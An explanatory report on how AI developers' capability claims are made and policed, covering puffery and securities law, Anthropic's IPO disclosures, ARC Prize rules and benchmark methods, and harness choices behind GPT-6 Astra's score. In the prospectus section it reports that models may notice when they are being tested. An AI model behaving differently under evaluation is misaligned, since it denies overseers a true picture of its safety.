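Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, drew a similar conclusion from the announced proof. He thinks models no longer lack the intelligence to greatly surpass people in every field, and that what remains is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Raj (2026) points out in *Superintelligence is arriving* that mathematicians were still checking the proof at the time. Even if the proof is correct, the work Wang lists is substantial. IBM's Watson team struggled with know-how and plumbing when it moved from quiz questions to medical records.

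On 30 November, Altman and Brockman used "superintelligence" for something that didn't exist yet and that they might refuse to build. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and that laboratories be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. As a shared measure, they suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

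A number is better than "AGI era" because outsiders could in principle check it. But perplexity depends on which text the testers choose, and a model's skill at predicting text isn't a direct measure of what it can do in a laboratory or a bank. Altman and Brockman also didn't say what the first limit should be or who would check it, so a rival could agree to the proposal without knowing what limit it had accepted.

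## Can the law punish exaggerated claims about AI?

Companies are also safer in court when they use undefined words like "AGI", because a judge needs a definition to decide whether a claim is false. American regulators have punished several companies for exaggerating what their AI could do, but mostly over claims that investigators could check against the product.

### Facts and puffery

Puffery is vague praise on which no reasonable buyer relies, such as "the best coffee in town". Sellers can use it freely, but a false statement of fact can cost them a fine or damages. In 1892, the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company told an English court that its offer of £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product was only puffery. The judges disagreed, partly because the company had advertised that it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere.

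"Scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" is a statement of fact, since testers with the same model, tasks and harness can rerun the test. "Welcome to the AGI era" is probably puffery. A disappointed customer could try to hold OpenAI to the definition of AGI in its Charter. OpenAI would probably win by arguing that the definition is too vague to test, and it could quote Altman calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

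Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that Papa John's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", was puffery on its own but became misleading when used with advertisements that compared the company's sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut hadn't proved that the claim mattered to customers. By the same reasoning, "AGI era" printed above a chart comparing Astra with office workers would be legally riskier than the same words at the end of a press briefing.

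Adding "I think" to a claim only partly protects the speaker. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about the documents companies file to sell shares, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. "I think we're there" would be much harder to defend in such a document if the company's own researchers had just concluded the opposite.

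A true number can also mislead. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over half-truths under the main anti-fraud rule, but not over pure silence. Quoting 99.9% without mentioning the enhanced harness might be a half-truth, while leaving the GDPval benchmark out of the launch materials looks more like silence. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by omitting a bad result than by misdescribing a good one.

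### The main American cases

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers. The table lists their best-known cases about AI claims. It also includes the criminal charges that federal prosecutors brought alongside the SEC's case against the founder of Nate, a shopping app.

| Company | Claim | What the authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
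|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big" | Delphia didn't have this capability | $225,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | Its drive-through system removed the need for human order-takers | Most orders needed human help, and another company owned the speech recognition in early units | Order to stop further violations, no fine, January 2025 |
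| Nate | Its app completed purchases by AI, with automation rates above 90% | The true rate was effectively zero, because contract workers made the purchases by hand | Fraud charges against founder Albert Saniger, April 2025 |
| DoNotPay, a legal services company | It sold "the world's first robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer | $193,000, notices to customers and a ban on such claims without evidence, final order in early 2025 |
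| Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text | The detector was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | Ban on accuracy claims without evidence, 2025 |

Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto settled without admitting the SEC's findings, and the charges against Saniger were allegations when prosecutors announced them. In the Presto and Nate cases, investigators could count how often a person did the work, so they didn't have to judge how intelligent the software was.

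Saniger faced up to 20 years in prison on each of two counts, but the other penalties were small. Delphia and Global Predictions paid $400,000 between them, while Nate had raised more than $40 million. Fines that small wouldn't deter a developer that could gain billions from a higher valuation, though bad publicity and private lawsuits might.

The FTC's case against DoNotPay is the most useful precedent for a phrase like "PhD-level". DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" and told customers that it could stand in for a real lawyer, which the FTC treated as a factual claim. The FTC requires companies to have reasonable evidence for such a claim before they make it, so it didn't have to prove that the robot was worse than a lawyer. If OpenAI sold a subscription by promising a PhD-level expert in anything, the FTC could ask for evidence that the claim held in every field, and a high score on GPQA's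 science questions wouldn't be enough. OpenAI could still argue that customers understand "PhD-level" as a loose comparison.

British and European law makes much the same distinction. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices tolerates exaggeration that consumers wouldn't take literally, and the British advertising code permits obvious puffery but requires advertisers to hold evidence for objective claims. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. In January 2026, Italy's competition authority closed an investigation into the Chinese developer DeepSeek after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can invent facts. That case was about a missing warning, so it offers little guidance on boasts about intelligence.

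### What changes when a developer sells shares

Fraud law already covers private companies, as in the case of Nate's founder. A public offering adds restrictions on what a company can say beforehand and makes it easier for investors to sue afterwards.

When Anthropic submitted its draft paperwork in June 2026, it published a two-paragraph notice under an SEC rule that limits such announcements, and made no claims there about how good its models were. Companies in this position can still publish routine product news for customers. OpenAI had also filed confidentially by the time of the Astra launch, and "Welcome to the AGI era" may not count as routine product news.

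Before a company sells shares to the public, SEC staff review its registration statement and may ask it to substantiate its business claims, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The review doesn't certify that the claims are true, and the staff don't run the company's models to check them.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives investors their strongest protection. If the registration statement (the full filing, including the prospectus given to investors) contains an important false statement, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them, and usually without showing that they read it. That matters because Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its shares for retail investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and few of them will have read hundreds of pages of legal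 prose. Directors and underwriters are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly.

The potential damages are far larger than the fines in the table. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports an offering of 980 million shares at $83. If the exposure of a false claim cut the share price to $63 while every original buyer still held their shares, their combined loss would be $20 × 980 million, or $19.6 billion. Most such lawsuits settle for a small fraction of the loss. Under Section 11, a buyer who paid the opening market price of $111.50 couldn't recover the $28.50 above the offer price.

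American law protects listed companies' forecasts if they carry meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection. Courts have a weaker doctrine that still gives companies some credit for warnings in these offerings. After a listing, executives therefore have more protection when they speculate about their next model than they had in the prospectus. False statements about current models become riskier, because investors can sue for fraud over a remark they never heard if it distorted the market price, though they must prove intent or recklessness.

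OpenAI has put off taking on these liabilities. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that Altman had signalled OpenAI's listing would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks. Fraud law still covers OpenAI's statements to private investors, but until the company registers an offering, nobody can sue it under Section 11 over an honest mistake in a claim about AGI.

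### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had discussed the risk of human extinction for years with little legal exposure. The State of AI pointed out in September 2026 that the company's officers and directors would soon have to sign a document describing that risk.

The prospectus Anthropic made public on 26 October cited an estimate that AI would add $22.5 trillion to the world economy by 2031 and suggested that the figure was probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. It also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX.

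The page count is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A company can be sued for leaving out a risk that later materialises, but there is very little downside to including one that never does. Lawyers therefore have reason to list a danger even if their client thinks it is unlikely.

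Specific admissions are better evidence. Anthropic wrote in a draft of its prospectus that its models may notice when people are testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). A company selling its models as dependable has little reason to invent that problem.

Anthropic also changed how it described one risk. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, quotes the October version as warning that the company might not identify "a significant acceleration in our rate of development until after it has occurred". A week later, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic added that it had already missed such an acceleration. Companies have a legal reason to make such a change, because American courts have let investors sue companies that described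 a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened.

The November amendments included a declared milestone. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) noted that Anthropic had published, the day before, a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the report covered a single model and the determination was about where the research is heading.

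Someone who read only that Anthropic had "met" the threshold would get an exaggerated idea of what its models could do. But Anthropic stated the basis for its judgement in the same sentence, as *Omnicare* encourages companies to do. IT之家 also mentioned the sceptics' view that a prospectus is partly promotional. A warning that research may soon speed up dramatically gives investors a good reason to buy the shares.

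Anthropic's public essays are blunter than its prospectus. *When AI builds itself* says that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. In the prospectus passage that Carpenter quotes, Anthropic warned that flaws could spread from one generation of Claude to the next and that, as a result, its ability to deploy useful models "could be adversely affected". Part of the difference comes from the SEC's rules, which ask for factors that make the investment risky, and these include product delays as well as human extinction.

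*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The prospectus sentence about existential risk uses "could" instead of giving a probability. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. That seems a fair reading of the tone, although a company that wanted to hide the danger wouldn't have mentioned existential risk at all.

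The documents also differ about slowing down. In September, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI improves (Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026)). thezvi read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". A court would struggle to test that promise. In 2017, a federal appeals court treated Hewlett-Packard's statements about its ethics code as aspirations, even though its chief executive had broken the code.

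By contrast, Amodei made a statement of fact when he announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (announcement reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Company records would show whether the delay happened and what caused it.

### What these rules miss

These laws protect people who buy a product or trade shares. If a developer understated its model's hacking ability and criminals then used the model against a hospital, the hospital couldn't sue as a misled investor. Securities law does cover some understatement. In the Supreme Court case *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders sued because they had sold too cheaply after their company falsely denied merger talks. But their complaint was about the sale price, and a developer could keep every investor well informed without telling the public anything.

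Enforcement also comes late. Nate ran out of money in January 2023, more than two years before prosecutors charged its founder. With the same delay, charges over a model launched in September 2026 would come around the end of 2028, after several newer generations had replaced it. A ministry deciding whether to tighten its cyber defences this winter can't wait for a judgment.

The rules also favour vague claims over precise ones. Suppose one developer says that its agent completes 80% of a published set of accounting tasks, and another says that its agent has "entered the AGI era". If both agents complete only 60% of the tasks, only the first developer has made a claim that is easy to prove false in court. Its lawyers might well advise it to make vaguer claims in future.

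## Does prize money produce general ability or skill at one test?

A prize competition rewards precise claims because the organisers pay only for a score they can check. But a competitor can earn that score without building a method that works on other tasks. Suppose a team can spend three months either developing a method that would also help with tax returns and laboratory reports, or studying the contest's puzzles for tricks. If the tricks add more points, the team has a better chance of winning the money by studying the puzzles.

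The ARC Prize is a competition built around the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Its organisers wanted to pay for general ability, and they wrote rules to stop competitors from preparing for the test.

### What the puzzles look like

One kind of ARC-AGI-1 task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each "before" grid, a few blocks float in empty space, and in each "after" grid, they lie at the bottom, as if they had fallen. The solver gets a new "before" grid and has two attempts to fill in every cell of its "after" grid correctly. The next task has a different rule, such as removing everything except the largest structure (Cognizant, *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, 2026). People find most of these tasks easy. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first two people to try the secret test tasks scored 97% and 98%.

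François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 with a paper that defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, one after ten hands and the other after ten million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent. A developer with enough data and computing power can train a system to do almost any known task well, so skill alone is weak evidence of how the system will handle an unknown one. ARC-AGI tasks therefore give few examples and require only knowledge that young children have, such as that objects persist and can block each other.

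The definition leaves out much of what customers pay for. A hospital would prefer a doctor who learned medicine slowly to a quick learner who has never studied it.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one task. For example, blocks might fall and then take the colour of whatever they land on. People needed about 300 seconds per task instead of 30, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version.

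ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the grids with small video games that have no instructions. The score for each level compares the number of actions with a human baseline and squares the ratio, so a system that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1%. This is closer to Chollet's definition because it penalises blind trial and error. But it counts only actions in the game, not how long a model reasons between moves or how much data its developer used to train it.

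### What each rule blocks

Secret test tasks stop competitors from memorising answers, as they can with the 25 ARC-AGI-3 games that are public. The foundation itself released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) announced a perfect score for an agent built on GPT-5.6, but the foundation doesn't accept results on the public games as a measure of progress towards AGI.

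Scores on a secret test can reveal what it contains. If an entrant changes how a program handles one type of puzzle and the score rises by a point, the secret set probably contains that type. By the end of 2024, four competitions had used the same 100 secret tasks and given entrants roughly 10,000 scores. ARC-AGI-2 therefore uses one secret set for scores during the contest and another for the final ranking.

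Limits on computing power stop competitors from raising their scores by paying for huge numbers of guesses. In 2024 each entry had 12 hours on a single processor, worth about $10. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a program could reach 85% without any new idea by writing and testing about 100 million candidate solutions per task, which would cost millions of dollars. Commercial models tested outside the contest faced no such limit. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate of $346,000 for the computing behind OpenAI's o3 result. But the contest limit covers only the test itself, so entrants can spend as much as they like on training beforehand, as *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) points out.

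Entries also run without internet access, so they can't send the secret tasks to a commercial model or to their makers. But this also excludes the strongest models, which run only on their developers' computers.

ARC Prize winners must publish their code, so other people can check whether a method is general or relies on tricks that work only on this test. In 2024, MindsAI got the top score, 55.5%, but gave up its prize to keep its method private. A company that expects to earn more from keeping its method secret than from the prize has reason to do the same.

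Separate awards for papers reward ideas that don't yet score well. In 2025 the best paper won $50,000, twice the prize for the top score. This rule changes the incentive most directly, because a researcher can win a prize without gaining the last few points on the test.

### From brute force to tiny networks

| Year | Benchmark | Teams | Top prize-winning score | Winner's main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
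| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | 20% | Program search |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 53.5% | Test-time training |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24.03% | Synthetic puzzles and test-time training |

The 2020 contest, which offered $20,000, predates the ARC Prize. The winner wrote a library of simple operations, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring a grid. The program tried combinations of them until one turned every "before" grid into its "after" grid, then applied that combination to the test. The computation required grows quickly with the number of steps, since 100 operations give a million three-step combinations and 10 billion five-step ones. The program still easily beat the entries based on deep learning, none of which scored above 1%.

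When the organisers later pooled all the 2020 entries, they found that 49% of the secret tasks had been solved by at least one team, nearly always by some form of brute force. A single program combining the entries would have scored lower, because it would have had to pick the right answers from those of hundreds of teams. But the figure means that brute force, which takes hardly any intelligence, could solve about half of a test of general intelligence. ARC Prize reported this flaw in its own benchmark, which makes the finding more credible.

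Two contests followed in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes, and the best score rose to 33%. Chollet and colleagues took the slow improvement as a sign that progress towards AGI had stalled. That is too strong a conclusion, because the prizes were small and few large laboratories were trying, so the scores may partly reflect a lack of effort.

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in 2024 with a grand prize of $600,000 for reaching 85%, which nobody won. The team that took first place, the ARChitects, used test-time training. Most language models stop learning once their developers finish training them. In test-time training, the program takes the few demonstrations in a puzzle, makes many more from them by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and briefly retrains the model on these before it answers. Models that predicted the "after" grid directly, without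 this step, never scored above 11%. Old-fashioned program search was still competitive, with one entry reaching 40%.

The top entry in 2025 came from NVARC, a team of two Nvidia researchers. They generated large numbers of artificial puzzles, trained a fairly small language model on them and added test-time training. Nvidia described the result as a breakthrough in "scalable, economical AGI-style reasoning". The score was accurate, but the description was inflated, because the model failed three quarters of the tasks even after the team had trained it specifically for such puzzles.

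Two of that year's prize-winning papers described small networks that cannot read text. The best paper presented the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters, or weights, compared with 4 billion in NVARC's model. TRM guesses the "after" grid and then revises its guess up to 16 times. The other paper presented CompressARC, an even smaller network that starts untrained on each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle's demonstrations.

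A company or researcher can also report a score accurately but misidentify its cause. TRM builds on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), whose makers emphasised its two-level design. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* roughly reproduced the claimed scores but found that an ordinary network of similar size did almost as well. Much of the performance came from repeatedly revising the answer, a process HRM's makers had barely described.

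### The 2026 competition

In 2026 ARC Prize offered $2 million across tracks for ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and papers, and scheduled the final results for 4 December. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize goes to the top score whether or not it reaches the 85% target, because this is the benchmark's last official contest. News that the grand prize has been won will therefore not mean that a system has reached the milestone that earlier grand prizes required.

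A strong ARC-AGI-2 result from late 2026 came partly from a program with no neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which searches for the shortest programs that explain a puzzle's demonstrations. It randomly changes a population of candidate programs and keeps the better ones, while simple pattern detectors guide the search. In a puzzle where blocks fall, "move everything down" is much shorter than a list of where each block went, so AlexNot would choose it.

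AlexNot alone solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at a cost of $0.000035 each. It needed less than five minutes for the contest's 240 secret tasks, which left time to run NVARC's 2025 system on the same hardware. Together they scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, about 7.5 points above NVARC's winning score. These figures come from AlexNot's makers. The gain suggests that the two systems solve different puzzles. Combining them was possible only because NVARC had to publish its code.

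ARC Prize awarded an interim prize for ARC-AGI-3 in June but gave no scores in its announcement. The winning team, Tufa Labs, used an openly available language model that plays by writing and running short programs. Tufa found that its hand-built tools made the model play worse. The third-placed entrant had written extra code for choosing between moves, but his best run used none of it. He also warned that results on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard. The organisers had hoped for this when they made the secret games different in kind from the public ones, so that tricks that work on the public games would not help on the secret ones.

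General models improved faster than the contest entries. When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best general model scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize. Astra couldn't have won the prize, because OpenAI doesn't publish the model and it can't run without internet access.

### Models that knew the colour code

Commercial developers have reason to want a high ARC-AGI score even without the prize money. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that four leading laboratories published their results on the benchmark in 2025. It also reports a sign that at least one model had become familiar with the test through training.

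People see ARC-AGI puzzles in colour, but a language model receives them as grids of numbers. Each number stands for an arbitrary colour, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet the model's written reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. Even given the ten colours, matching them to the numbers at random would get both right only once in 90 tries on average.

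This is very strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC-AGI material, but much weaker evidence that Google cheated. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, and any large collection of web pages would probably include them. Knowing the code also doesn't reveal the answers to secret tasks. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or measure how much it helped.

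A developer could go much further without seeing any of the secret tasks. The foundation's paper describes how a model can invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, keep the solutions that pass an automatic check and train on those. After millions of rounds, few of the secret puzzles would be truly new to it. This defeats the purpose of the test by Chollet's definition, because the model has already had extensive practice on similar puzzles. The foundation believes something like this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose.

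### Puzzle tricks or useful methods?

A general method should still work when the puzzles change. The table compares specialised systems on the first two versions of the benchmark. One is a small network that mvakde trained from scratch, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. The useful comparison is across each row, because scores in different rows come from different sets of tasks, and the makers of the last two systems measured their own ARC-AGI-1 scores on public tasks.

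| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 32% | 2% |
| TRM | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | 20–34% | 4% |
| mvakde's network | 44% | 7% |
| Cognizant's network | 76% | 17% |

Every system lost more than three quarters of its score. Part of the drop came from harder puzzles, since people also took ten times as long to solve them. But ordinary people could still solve them without training, and the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved.

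The table also shows that a narrow system can score well on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's network, which has 75 million parameters and learned only from ARC data in about four hours, can solve 76% of the public tasks but can do nothing else. A similar score from a chatbot is therefore now hardly any evidence that the chatbot can learn new skills in general.

Harnesses can be just as narrow. In an early test of ARC-AGI-3, researchers hired by the foundation wrote harnesses after seeing only three games. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

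The organisers can answer that useful methods often start out narrow. Refinement, in which a system drafts an answer, checks it and tries again, became the main theme of the 2025 contest. The start-up Poetiq used it to raise Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% on ARC-AGI-2, and reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5. Refinement should help wherever a program can check the answer, as in much of coding. Case and Danger also adapted AlexNot to find equations in noisy data from physics, biology and business, but it rediscovered known equations, which is easier than finding new ones.

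It is harder to tell whether the prize caused any of this. The foundation's own example of an idea that spread is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. That technique came from Google researchers, not ARC competitors, and was later built into products such as OpenAI's o1. MindsAI was already using test-time training on the puzzles in 2023, before the ARC Prize existed, though an older contest offered smaller prizes. Chollet and colleagues more plausibly credit the prize with popularising test-time training and getting working code published. They predicted in 2024 that the technique would catch on more widely from 2026, but a forecast by the organisers is weak evidence that it did.

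General models had also overtaken the specialists on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 37.6% at $2.20 per task, while NVARC scored 24% at about $0.20. Opus can also draft a contract or debug a website. Some of its score may come from practice on similar puzzles, but its wider abilities were developed by a company that wanted paying customers. On this evidence, the prize money mostly produced cheap, specialised puzzle-solvers and public code that helped others build on them.

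In 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD rental company, offered the $1 million Netflix Prize to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. The winners did so in 2009 by blending hundreds of models. Netflix never used the full system, and its engineers said in 2012 that the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the work. Netflix was also moving to streaming, where it could see what people watched and relied less on predicted star ratings.

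The prize money did buy Netflix something useful. The company adopted two methods from an entry that had won an interim prize in 2007. Together they cut the typical error from about 0.95 stars to 0.88, an improvement of roughly 7.5%. Most of the practical value therefore came in the first year, and the next two years went into the last few percentage points of improvement, which mattered for the prize but hardly at all for customers. This favours interim prizes and paper awards of the kind ARC Prize uses, because they pay for a good method before competitors start blending all their models.

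### Sixty programs for sixty tasks

A company can claim victory on a benchmark without entering a contest or accepting its rules. On 4 November 2026, the Swedish company Unizen AI announced that its "engine" had beaten all 18 combinations of frontier models and agent software in the paper that introduced ASI-Bench, a benchmark named after artificial superintelligence. Researchers from Tsinghua, MIT and other universities published the benchmark in August, with 60 research tasks in 11 scientific fields. Unizen AI reported 79.86 points out of 100, against 55.84 for the best model, and said the whole run cost about $0.20 on a laptop.

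According to the press release, Unizen AI worked out a method for each task in advance and wrote it as a program, so no language model was involved when the engine ran. The frontier models had to find a method during the test. This makes the comparison unfair, although Unizen AI's programs did compute their answers rather than retrieve stored ones.

ASI-Bench poses each task at several levels of guidance, from the full method down to only the goal and the data, to measure how well a system can find a method for itself. The models' average fell from 50.91 with full guidance to 26.62 with only the goal and data, while Unizen AI's score barely moved. That steady score isn't evidence of robust intelligence, because the engine doesn't read the guidance and its makers had already found the method.

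Unizen AI also scored itself, using the benchmark's public software on public versions of the tasks, for which the reference answers are available. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that it fitted its programs to the answers, though this doesn't prove that it did. An official score on the private versions would have required the company to give its outputs to the organisers, and it declined in order to protect its intellectual property. It instead offered a cryptographic record of every score, which can show that nobody changed the numbers afterwards, but not that the test was a fair comparison.

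Unizen AI disclosed nearly all of this in the release, including that the result was unofficial and that it had built the engine for each task in advance. Putting the two sets of scores side by side still inflates the result. The $0.20 covers electricity and wear on the laptop, but not the cost of writing the programs. A bank that needs the same sixty calculations every day might be very happy with sixty programs that are cheap to run, but before hiring the company for a new problem, it would need to know how long a new program takes to write.

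## How do AI developers choose the scores they announce?

Unizen AI wrote a separate program for each task. A developer with a general model can raise its score without writing a new program, by changing the test conditions. It chooses the software, computing power and model version, and can try several combinations before announcing a result. All the scores may be accurate, but the developer has an incentive to announce the highest because it makes the best headline.

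### Two harnesses for Astra

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the developer's computers during a test. It ran the model with two harnesses and at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
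|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

Some launch coverage gave the best Standard score as 66%, as Chollet did in a post, but the published table says 62.7%.

The harnesses differ in what information they carry over from one move to the next. Each move in a game is a separate request to the model, which reasons privately before moving. It might work out that touching a red square sends the player back to the start, but that conclusion is available at the next move only if the harness keeps it.

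OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, after every action. Sol then had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Sol could therefore lose a rule one move after discovering it and later lose the evidence for it.

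OpenAI changed two settings, which together raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. Retained reasoning gives the model its earlier thoughts with each new request, and compaction summarises a long record instead of deleting the beginning. The Provider Adapter harness has both features, while the Standard harness relies on notes that the model chooses to carry forward.

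A model that retains the rules also needs less reasoning per move, which helps explain why the better score cost less. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast in cases where Astra succeeded with both harnesses. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

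OpenAI led its announcement with Astra's score of 99.9%. Its launch table listed that score beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both measured with ARC Prize's official harness. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that Astra ran with two changed settings "to better match real-world performance", but doesn't mention that the other models ran without them.

OpenAI has a good argument for the higher figure. ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, use retained reasoning and compaction, and other developers can switch them on. A test that erases the model's reasoning between moves measures a setup that few customers use. It can also make a model look much weaker than it is. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and a reader could easily have concluded that such models can't learn simple games.

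Chollet accepted much of this argument in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to all users of a developer's interface. He acknowledged that this might make comparisons uneven, but considered that acceptable if developers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

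The argument for using 62.7% is that comparisons need equal conditions. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, says that Opus 5 scored 99.95% when run with the Strands harness. The vendor's claim is unverified, but if it is even roughly right, most of the 70-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 in OpenAI's table comes from the harness.

ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". The 99.9% score fairly measures how well Astra plays these games with OpenAI's usual memory features. The fair comparison for judging the model's improvement over Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, because comparing 99.9% with 7.8% mixes that improvement with the effect of the harness. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without a warning.

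The Decoder's comparison of Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% was also flawed because Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's came from the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

### The o3 that OpenAI announced and the o3 it sold

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed a reasoning model called o3. It scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles when it produced six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% when it produced 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing power. The higher-scoring run cost an estimated $346,000, or roughly $3,460 for each of the 100 puzzles.

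OpenAI didn't explain how it turned the samples into answers, but majority voting, which means submitting the most common answer, shows why extra attempts can help. Suppose a model solves a puzzle on 30% of attempts, and no particular wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time. A single attempt will probably fail, but among 1,024 attempts the correct answer will almost certainly be the most common, so majority voting will select it.

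When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize measured 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort on ARC-AGI-1. At high effort, too many requests failed for a full result. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products, and that every available setting used less computing power than the preview had. Customers therefore got a model that scored about 35 points below the preview's 87.5%, though at a tiny fraction of the cost. ARC Prize later recorded 6.5% for the released o3 at high effort on the harder ARC-AGI-2, at $0.83 per task.

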